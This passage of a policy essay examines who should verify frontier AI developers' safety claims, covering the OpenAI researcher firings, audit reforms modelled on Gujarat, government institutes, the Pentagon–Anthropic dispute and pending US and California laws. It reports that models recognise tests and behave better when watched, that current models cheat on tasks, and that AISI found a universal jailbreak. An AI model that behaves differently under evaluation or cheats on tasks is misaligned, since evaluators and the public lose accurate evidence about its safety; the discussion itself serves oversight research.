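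In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

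OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They said the decision was not about raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them. Financial Express printed their statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

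These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. If that is right, both sides agree that contact with outsiders played some part, but disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the firings or a pretext. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal, but a company with a weak case would say the same. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts.

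Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR in November, though on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

Evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff whichever account is true. The remaining employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders, but they don't know exactly which conversations were not allowed. Suppose 20 employees know about a problem, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to 33%. OpenAI could undo some of this damage, without discussing the three cases, by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator.

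### Tests that a model can recognise

Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke. Their errors usually came from dishonesty, which a college could show by measuring again with the same equipment. AI evaluators have no instruments this reliable. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, finds it hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient, but he still counts their results among the best evidence about safety.

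One reason for the weakness, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), is that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to see how models act when the models believe nobody is watching.

In the earlier example, 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass the test, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. Suppose an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and then behaves exactly like a safe one. It passes 57.5% of the time overall, and the ratio falls to about 1.65. If it recognises the test nine times in ten, the ratio is about 1.09, so a pass is slightly weaker evidence than the developer's own statement that the model is safe (1.11). An evaluator with no conflicts of interest would get the same misleading result as one paid by the developer.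 Repeating the test would help little, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

METR is working on several remedies for the risk that a model recognises when it is being tested. Testers could build simulations realistic enough to pass for ordinary use, but METR is not sure this is feasible. They could also examine the model's internals or written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Companies could track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use. METR has also begun to study whether AI systems can tamper with evaluations.

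Weak tests can still support some conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it. His claim covers only current models and one kind of motive, and a competent evaluator should be able to state such limits.

An evaluator should also be able to say when her measurements have stopped working. In June 2026, METR said that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. An evaluator loses some prestige by admitting this, but she gives readers a reason to believe her when she makes no such caveat. If she must win her next contract from a developer, she has less reason to admit it, since the developer is paying for a clear result.

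### Comparing the remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a leading company, this would have been between $10 million and $50 million in 2025, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

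This would combine two of the changes made in Gujarat, central payment and outside assignment. It could also pay for evaluators' use of the models, so METR would no longer need free tokens. The fund would be voluntary, which is its weak point. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money, so the companies might shape the rules on who qualifies as an evaluator. A company that disliked the evaluators could also stop contributing. Only a compulsory levy would prevent that, which would need a law.

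Random assignment is harder with AI than with factories because there are so few evaluators. In Gujarat, more than 30 audit firms could do much the same job, but a specialist in biological weapons cannot replace a specialist in deceptive models. Some fields might therefore have only one evaluator available. An outside body could still choose the evaluator, which would at least stop the developer from picking the most lenient one.

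Rotation is meant to keep an evaluator from growing too close to a company over years of working with it. Gujarat already required rotation through the three-year limit, but its auditors still filed false reports. Because plants hired their own auditors, an auditor who had to leave one plant needed a reputation for leniency to be hired by the next. Rotation also loses what an evaluator has learned about a company. METR's understanding of Anthropic changed several times during its eleven-week study, and a new team would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. For AI, an outside body might assign an evaluator for three or four years and then require a change.

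Back-checks would need a second team to repeat a random share of the first team's work on the same version of the model. This would expose invented results and careless mistakes. But if both teams used a test the model recognised, they would get the same wrong result, so the second team should design some of its own tests.

| Remedy | What it mainly addresses | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
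| Pooled levy | Payment | Part of the Gujarat package | Companies may control or leave a voluntary fund |
| Assignment by a third party | Appointment | Part of the Gujarat package; now state policy there | Few qualified evaluators |
| Rotation | Long relationships | Did not prevent false reports in Gujarat | Loses knowledge of the company |
| Back-checks | Dishonesty and carelessness | Part of the Gujarat package; basis of PCAOB inspections | Both teams may share a flawed method |
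| Published error records | Competence | PCAOB deficiency rates | The inspectors may grow lenient |
| Protected channels for staff | Employees' fear of talking | Mainly argument so far | The employer can give another reason for a dismissal |

An error record would be especially useful in AI, where nobody yet knows which evaluators are good. Each evaluator could state in advance how likely she thinks a certain kind of incident is, and a separate body could later publish how her forecasts turned out. If she gives each of 40 such incidents a 5% chance over several years and ten of them happen, readers will know that she underestimates risk. The record will take years to build, and for very rare disasters it may never include enough cases to judge an evaluator. The non-profit Partnership on AI recommends quicker measures. Evaluators' professional bodies would have members review each other's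 work and would publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. They might also require members to carry indemnity insurance, once insurers offer it.

Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which evaluators can report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. The OpenAI dismissals are a reason to open it to employees too. Reports should go to someone outside the company. The channel would work better if an employer had to give its evidence to an outside body before dismissing anyone who had recently used the channel. This would protect honest staff while still letting the employer dismiss leakers once it had shown that they broke the rules.

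The results from Gujarat suggest adopting several of these measures together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes supported each other. Without random assignment, a plant could still have chosen a lenient auditor, and without back-checks, a better-paid auditor could still have taken a bribe.

### Whether strict rules exclude the experts

The people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Many still own shares, and some would like to go back. If the rules excluded everyone with ties to these companies, the remaining evaluators might be impartial but unable to notice when a test has gone wrong.

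Past a certain point, giving up skill to gain independence leaves readers worse off. In the earlier example, a 30% chance that a skilled evaluator would report favourably regardless of the evidence cut the likelihood ratio of her verdict from 10 to 2.6. If an honest but less skilled evaluator misread the same evidence one time in three, the ratio would be only about 1.8.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that regulators seldom have to choose between independence and competence. The same audit firms reported more honestly once someone other than the plants they audited assigned them, paid them and checked their work, so the regulator did not need to find new auditors. AI governance could use existing experts under similar arrangements.

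Different connections also call for different rules. An evaluator who left a developer two years ago and holds no shares may only need to disclose the past job. One who owns shares in the developer stands to lose money if she reports a serious danger, so she should sell them or work on a different company. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former staff usually cannot sell their shares for some time. Until they can, they could teach colleagues or design tests, but should not judge that developer. Banning evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it would address the conflict of interest created by hoping for a job there, though evaluators would want more pay.

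Money may be the larger obstacle to hiring skilled people. Barnes wrote that METR's recruitment was partly limited by its fundraising, because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. A levy that let evaluators offer competitive salaries would therefore help with competence as well as independence.

Some knowledge will still be available only from the developer's staff, which is why METR relied on two Anthropic researchers in the autumn of 2026. An evaluator can accept such help and remain fairly independent if she decides what to ask, checks the important answers against records, and tells readers which of her findings depend on the developer's staff.

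## The case against leaving verification to one company or one government

Evaluators are more reliable when someone other than the developer assigns them, pays them and checks their work. The obvious candidate for that role is a government, as it was for Gujarat's factories. The argument for involving more than one government, or bodies outside government, has five premises:

1. A developer gains from a favourable finding about itself.
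2. A government may also be a customer, promoter, military user or rival of the developers it checks, and its policy can change with an election.
3. The relying parties include competing companies and foreign states, which discount a finding by either a developer or a single government.
4. More of these parties can believe a body that no single interested party controls.
5. That gain outweighs the cost in secrecy, speed and accountability.

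If all five claims are true, verification should not rest with any single company or government. The first four show only that a wider arrangement would have an advantage. Someone could accept those four and still prefer a national agency because they think the alternatives are too slow or too likely to leak information.

### What a developer gains from a finding

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a "universal jailbreak", a general way to bypass them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity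 jailbreaks for hacking, but AISI could not properly test that version.

OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but the public had only the company's word for it. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, organised the tests used to clear it, and decided when to release it.

A developer can also gain from an alarming finding. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few hands. He was talking about Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public. Altman runs a competitor and offered no evidence about Anthropic's motives, but a frightening result can make a model look powerful. A developer's interests may therefore bias its findings in either direction. This slightly strengthens the case for an outside check, because readers can't correct for a bias if they don't know which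 way it runs.

### The American and British institutes

The US government does much of its testing through a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

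In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that, with these agreements, all five major American developers had agreed to testing before release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and it could test them in classified facilities, which are good conditions for testing a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon.

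But the agreements are voluntary, and no law guarantees that the centre will continue to exist. It also has more than one job. The announcement calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and says the agreements will help officials understand international competition in AI. Because the centre needs companies' consent and is expected to work with them, it has some reason not to upset them.

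The centre also depends on whichever administration is in office. Its director Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days in April. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His past work for developers was a possible conflict of interest, but he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to a July report, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

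By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, since an evaluator who works closely with a president is more likely to get his attention but also less likely to publish findings that embarrass him.

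Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but now that the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders would probably not notice if it did.

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the country's AI industry. The institute's budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year, by the Associated Press' figures. It too relies on developers' cooperation. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft signed an agreement with the institute in May similar to the American one. It counts in the institute's favour that the jailbreak finding became public even though it was awkward for OpenAI. But Transformer argues that such testing achieves little if the evaluators cannot verify the version that goes on sale and the company does not have to listen to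 them.

A third arrangement gives a spy agency the deciding role. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The government then asks developers to provide those models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The NSA was also reportedly using Mythos by April, so it may want to use the abilities it is supposed to assess.

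The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the technical assessment while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from developers and could catch the NSA's mistakes. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which buys AI for military use, so the proposal protects findings from company influence more than from government influence.

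### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

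On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. It is hard to see how one honest assessment of Anthropic could support both threats. Anthropic refused, and the government applied the label, ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company.

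In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. According to the order, the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions under review. The main technical argument had been that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after installation. The government backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only its claim that it could not "trust" Anthropic. Yet the Pentagon had earlier given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had recorded no supply chain concern about it before 2 March.

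In September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings could stand. Judge Lin read the law in her case as requiring a bad motive, and the appeals judges did not dispute that Anthropic had none. But they read the law in their case as requiring only that Hegseth's concern be reasonable. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), they wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

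Their evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Judge Lin had also considered. She noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had helped fix the problem, and that nothing indicated the agency suspected malice or negligence.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

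Whichever court is right, the Pentagon was judging a supplier while arguing with it about a contract. The memorandum came from Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic's chief executive. He later joined President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which the president says is meant to keep the country dominant in AI.

The Pentagon had a legitimate worry. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that an army faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An outside tester could have resolved part of this uncertainty by giving the government version of Claude several hundred tasks that the contract allowed and counting the refusals. The tester could not have predicted what Anthropic would put in later versions, but the contract could have required a new test before each update.

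Anthropic also had to rely on the Pentagon's word. Anthropic's two restrictions were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude. If the Pentagon had agreed to them, outsiders would have found its promise as hard to check as most developers' promises about safety.

### Whether foreigners and competitors believe a government

China requires companies to get state approval for generative AI models before public release. In *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen argues that this certification is not credible in Europe or other allied markets, because purchasing officials cannot justify spending based on a certificate their stakeholders do not recognise. He cites no survey or lost sale, and he is arguing for American advantage, but his reasoning is plausible. Officials in Beijing would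 probably have the same doubts about an American certificate.

Nguyen's own example of aviation shows that foreigners do not always doubt a single government's findings. Foreign airlines adopted American safety standards, which he credits to a US government board's openness in investigating crashes. Such findings can evidently persuade foreigners if the government's investigators have a long public record that includes reports embarrassing to their own country's manufacturers, but an AI centre that no longer publishes cannot build such a record.

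Competing companies don't always dismiss government testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American government's testing centre more funding and support. Anthropic lets the centre test its models, but has more reason for doubt after its experience with the Pentagon.

Governments outside the US and UK often have no findings of their own to compare with American or British ones. When Anthropic limited Mythos to American organisations and the UK institute, central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried that they were at a disadvantage, and they could not test the model themselves.

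Clearance from a wider body could be much stronger evidence than clearance from one government's agency. Suppose, as before, that an evaluator's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a developer's claim. A Chinese official thinks there is a 70% chance that an American agency would clear an American model whatever it found. For her, the agency's clearance has a ratio of only about 1.35. If Chinese inspectors saw the same evidence and also cleared the model, and she thought there was only a 10% chance that they would clear it whatever they found, the two clearances together would have a ratio of about 6.0.

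American readers might also benefit from inspections by a rival country. Its inspectors have little reason to favour an American company, so if they agree with an American agency's findings, that is stronger evidence than agreement from a second American agency with the same interests as the first.

Accusations from a developer's opponents are weaker evidence than their approvals, because a rival's inspectors or a government angry with the developer might object whatever they saw. An unfavourable finding from an honest evaluator would lower a reader's belief in the claim from 0.70 to 0.11. If there were a 30% chance that the evaluator would have condemned the model regardless, the same finding would lower that belief only to 0.46. A body that includes a developer's opponents is therefore more credible when it clears the developer than when it finds against it.

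It is also hard to find a verifier that no interested party controls. Nguyen notes that AI evaluators get most of their money from a small group of like-minded philanthropists and from the developers they evaluate. Private evaluators with the same donors might make the same mistake. The UK institute is among METR's listed supporters, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators. Nguyen proposes that Congress provide $50 million to $100 million a year, which would reduce evaluators' dependence on donors and developers but create some dependence on the US government.

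### The argument for leaving it to the state

A state can compel a developer to open its records, fine it for hiding them and prosecute its executives for lying, while a private evaluator can only ask to see the records. The Associated Press notes that the big developers can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Nguyen, who thinks no single body can do all the work, accepts that some of it requires a state. Only Congress can protect companies from liability when they report their own failures, and no group of companies can force a rival to take part.

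States are also better at keeping dangerous secrets, because they have staff with security clearances, classified laboratories and laws against leaking. An international body would need some of the same information about weapons and unreleased models, and each additional member state would add another way for it to leak. A national agency can act within hours, while a body with many members may first have to agree on what counts as an emergency.

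The most serious objection to outside verification is about democracy. How much danger a country should accept in return for better medicines, higher incomes or a stronger army is a political question. Voters can remove a government that answers it badly, but they cannot remove METR's directors or the foundations that support it, and they have even less influence over an international body. If an outside verifier's finding could block a model by itself, unelected people would be making one of the most important decisions in politics. A developer unhappy with its own government could also appeal to a friendlier body abroad.

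An outside body can go wrong in the same ways as a government agency. Developers could capture it by hiring its best staff or supplying most of its experts. If every country relied on it, one bad test would mislead all of them, whereas national agencies using different tests might catch each other's mistakes.

Separating the finding from the decision answers much of the democratic objection. A verifier can report that a model helps novices make a toxin in 4% of attempts, and an elected government can decide whether 4% is too many. The separation is not complete, because choosing what to test is partly political. A body that spends its whole budget testing whether humans could lose control of AI will produce little evidence about discrimination. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the current American approach already treats AI as a matter of national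 security at the expense of privacy and civil rights. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting the questions and leaving verifiers to answer them.

Voters also can't hold a government to account for what they don't know about. The White House said in August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models, but it did not publish the framework or say how it would measure the models (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Americans who want to vote against bad AI testing would need to know what the tests are and what the results were. A second verifier with the right to publish would help them, so here the democratic argument favours adding one.

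A government can use its powers without doing the checking itself. It can require developers to admit outside verifiers and punish anyone who deceives them. That would keep the state's main advantage and still give the public a finding from someone other than the government.

Parts of a government can also check each other, as when Judge Lin ruled against the president. A national AI evaluator would have fewer of the conflicts described above if it had its own budget, a duty to publish and a head whom the president could not easily dismiss. But its independence would be weakest on national security, because courts tend to defer to the executive there. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to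 a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict.

The benefits of outside verification seem to outweigh the drawbacks when the verifiers work alongside a state and leave the decisions to it. The case for taking decisions away from states is much weaker. In an emergency, such as a model attacking hospitals, one agency should act without waiting for other verifiers and let them review its evidence afterwards.

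### Three meanings of "beyond"

People who want verification to go beyond any one company or government can mean quite different things.

One version is a body above governments, with its own inspectors and some authority over its members. Harack mentions the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries put industries that had supplied their armies under a common authority after the Second World War. Nuclear inspectorates are another partial model. This version is justified only if every premise holds in a strong form. Foreign states would have to distrust national findings even when several countries agreed on them, and the gain in trust would have to outweigh the loss of national control.

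Another option is for rivals to verify jointly, as in a neutral data centre where both sides watch the computers. This doesn't require a neutral verifier, because each side is there to stop the other from cheating. The premises about governments' interests and foreigners' distrust directly support this arrangement. It is less useful to outsiders, since two rival powers might both want to hide their military uses of AI from their own citizens and from smaller countries.

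The last version is a set of separate verifiers, such as a national institute, a foreign one and a private evaluator, who can examine the same evidence and criticise each other's work. The argument for it rests mainly on the conflicts of interest of developers and governments. It needs only a modest form of the claim about belief, because a reader need trust just one of the verifiers, or think it unlikely that all of them would fail in the same way.

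| | Premises that matter most | Who is most likely to believe a clean finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body above governments | All five, in a strong form | States with no verifier of their own | One error misleads everyone; voters have little control |
| A body run by rivals | Governments have interests; foreign states discount each other's findings | The rivals themselves | Deadlock; a shared interest in secrecy |
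| Several verifiers | Developers and governments both have interests | Anyone who trusts at least one of them | Shared donors or methods; more people know the secrets |

The argument is strongest as a case for several verifiers, because that version requires the least and lets a government remain one of them. This arrangement would not satisfy a hostile state unless its own inspectors were included, which in practice means adding a body that the rival states run jointly. The five premises do not require a world authority.

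### When two competent verifiers disagree

When there are several verifiers, they will sometimes disagree. For example, a national institute might report that it can defeat a new model's safeguards, while a private evaluator with equal skill and access reports that they hold. The developer may want to release the model within days.

When a government institute and a private evaluator disagree about a model's safeguards, they may have tested different versions. With GPT-5.5, the UK institute broke the safeguards on one version and OpenAI's outside testers cleared a later one, so both could have been right. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the model and its safeguards would show whether the versions match. If they do, the institute can give the private evaluator its attack method to repeat. A successful repeat would show that the safeguards can be broken, however many other attacks had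 failed.

The verifiers might then agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts. One might think an attack that takes six hours of expert work is too easy, while the other thinks few criminals could manage it. The two American courts differed over Anthropic in much the same way, applying different standards to what seems to have been partly the same evidence. More testing won't resolve this kind of disagreement, so someone with authority has to say which standard applies.

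Other disagreements come from imperfect tests. Suppose each verifier objects to 80% of unsafe models and mistakenly to 10% of safe ones, and that the verifiers' errors are independent.

| Rule for delaying a release | Unsafe models delayed | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| A single verifier objects | 80% | 10% |
| Either of two verifiers objects | 96% | 19% |
| Both verifiers object | 64% | 1% |

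With these figures, a split verdict is about 1.8 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, so a reader who began with a 0.70 belief that the model was safe should lower it to 0.57. A single body that settled its internal disputes before publishing would have hidden the disagreement from the reader.

The best rule depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay. Letting either verifier delay a release makes sense if the model might help someone start a pandemic, but probably not if it might give poor tax advice. A body run by two rival countries would need to choose its rule with special care, because a country that could delay the other's models by objecting would be tempted to object to all of them.

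A legislature could set a rule for handling disputes over each kind of danger. For the most serious dangers, the rule could delay a model's release for up to 30 days while a third verifier examines only the disputed point, and require a named official to make the final decision and publish the reasons. The legislature would have to set these rules before the first dispute, while nobody knows which developer they will help.

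## Verification bodies under national and state law

Legislatures have begun to decide who may check AI developers and on what terms. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on the subject, two members of Congress proposed a federal system, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its own rules. These measures differ in who authorises verifiers, who chooses and pays them, what they may demand to see, what the public can read, and what happens after a bad finding.

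### Regulatory markets

The federal proposal resembles an idea from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They proposed dividing the regulator's job between the government and private bodies. The government would decide what outcome it wants and license the bodies to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these bodies, which would compete for clients. The government would watch the results and take away the licence of any body whose clients fell short.

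For example, a government might set a maximum number of serious injuries per million miles for self-driving cars. One licensed body might inspect the software, while another might run thousands of simulated crashes. The government would not have to know in advance which method was better, because it could judge by the injury figures.

Supporters think this approach suits AI because the technology changes faster than legislators can amend statutes. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the federal bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. A private body can also pay more than a government department for people who understand frontier models. But the approach only works if the government can observe the outcomes, which is much easier for car crashes than for catastrophes that have not yet happened.

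### From licence to revocation

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the fullest attempt to write such a system into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It covers one part of a broader draft they had released earlier, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check the largest developers under a federal licence. An IVO would go through these steps:

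1. It applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with a plan that sets out its tests, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
2. A "very large" developer hires it. These are developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.
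3. It asks for unredacted records, systems and interviews with staff. The developer must provide whatever is reasonably necessary, and the IVO must report any material limit on its access.
4. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously.
5. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
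6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
7. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.
8. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or relies on obsolete methods. She must also do so if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

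The simultaneous report is a considerable improvement on the contracts evaluators have signed so far. A developer could still hide a finding from the public, but not from the government. Officials may also see the unredacted version and review any redaction they think is too broad.

The bill is less clear about what happens when a developer rejects the IVO's advice. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but none for a response the IVO considers inadequate. The Under Secretary could write regulations that require some corrections. Without such regulations, a developer whose model is unsafe but not imminently catastrophic might face no penalty except embarrassment.

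The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable because few small organisations could get insurance against a disaster that killed thousands of people. But this protection leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work, and an IVO that missed a catastrophic risk would probably keep its licence until the catastrophe happened.

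According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and it was still pending in September. It has three sponsors from each party. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

In a regulatory market, the developer chooses its verifier, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. Suppose five licensed verifiers each pass 95% of safe models, but pass 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of unsafe ones, respectively.

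| How the developer gets its pass | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief that the model is safe, starting from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government assigns a verifier at random | 30% | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| Every developer picks the most lenient verifier | 50% | 1.9 | 0.82 |
| The developer tries all five in private and publishes one pass | 85% | 1.2 | 0.73 |

The last row assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. The federal bill would largely prevent this kind of shopping, because the government would receive every completed report. But its licensing and assessment rules would not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one after a bad report.

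Competition could also raise standards. A developer with a safe model loses nothing in this example by choosing the strictest verifier, and a pass from that verifier has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If customers and insurers knew which verifier was strict, careful developers would hire it, and choosing a lenient one would look suspicious. Nobody currently knows which AI verifiers are strict. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field as growing but young. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, says it takes no money from AI companies.

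Clark and Hadfield propose that the government judge verifiers by their results, but results are weak evidence of a verifier's strictness when the harm is rare. Suppose a strict verifier's clients each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a lenient verifier's clients each have a 2% chance. If each verifier has four clients for five years, the strict one has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient one about a 67% chance. A clean record is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely for the strict verifier as for the lenient one.

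The Under Secretary would need other ways to tell them apart. The bill would allow, but not require, her to order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. If she ordered them at random, they could work like the back-checks in Gujarat. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they seem.

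At first, there may be too few verifiers for developers to shop around. Developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity for a client. If there were only one, developers would have no choice, but the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke its licence because no other IVO could take over its work. Fathom welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace, but building one could take several years.

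### California's voluntary system

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the system that the two laws call for will not exist until 2028 or 2029. Fathom was the source of SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and the bill became much weaker as it moved through the legislature.

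CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the successive versions of this California bill. At first, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Legislators then dropped both the certificates and the presumption. They also abandoned a plan for a state commission that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have set minimum and advanced standards for AI audits.

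The final law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO must have technical expertise and be independent of the control of the company it assesses. It may charge the company market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO that consider factors such as false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

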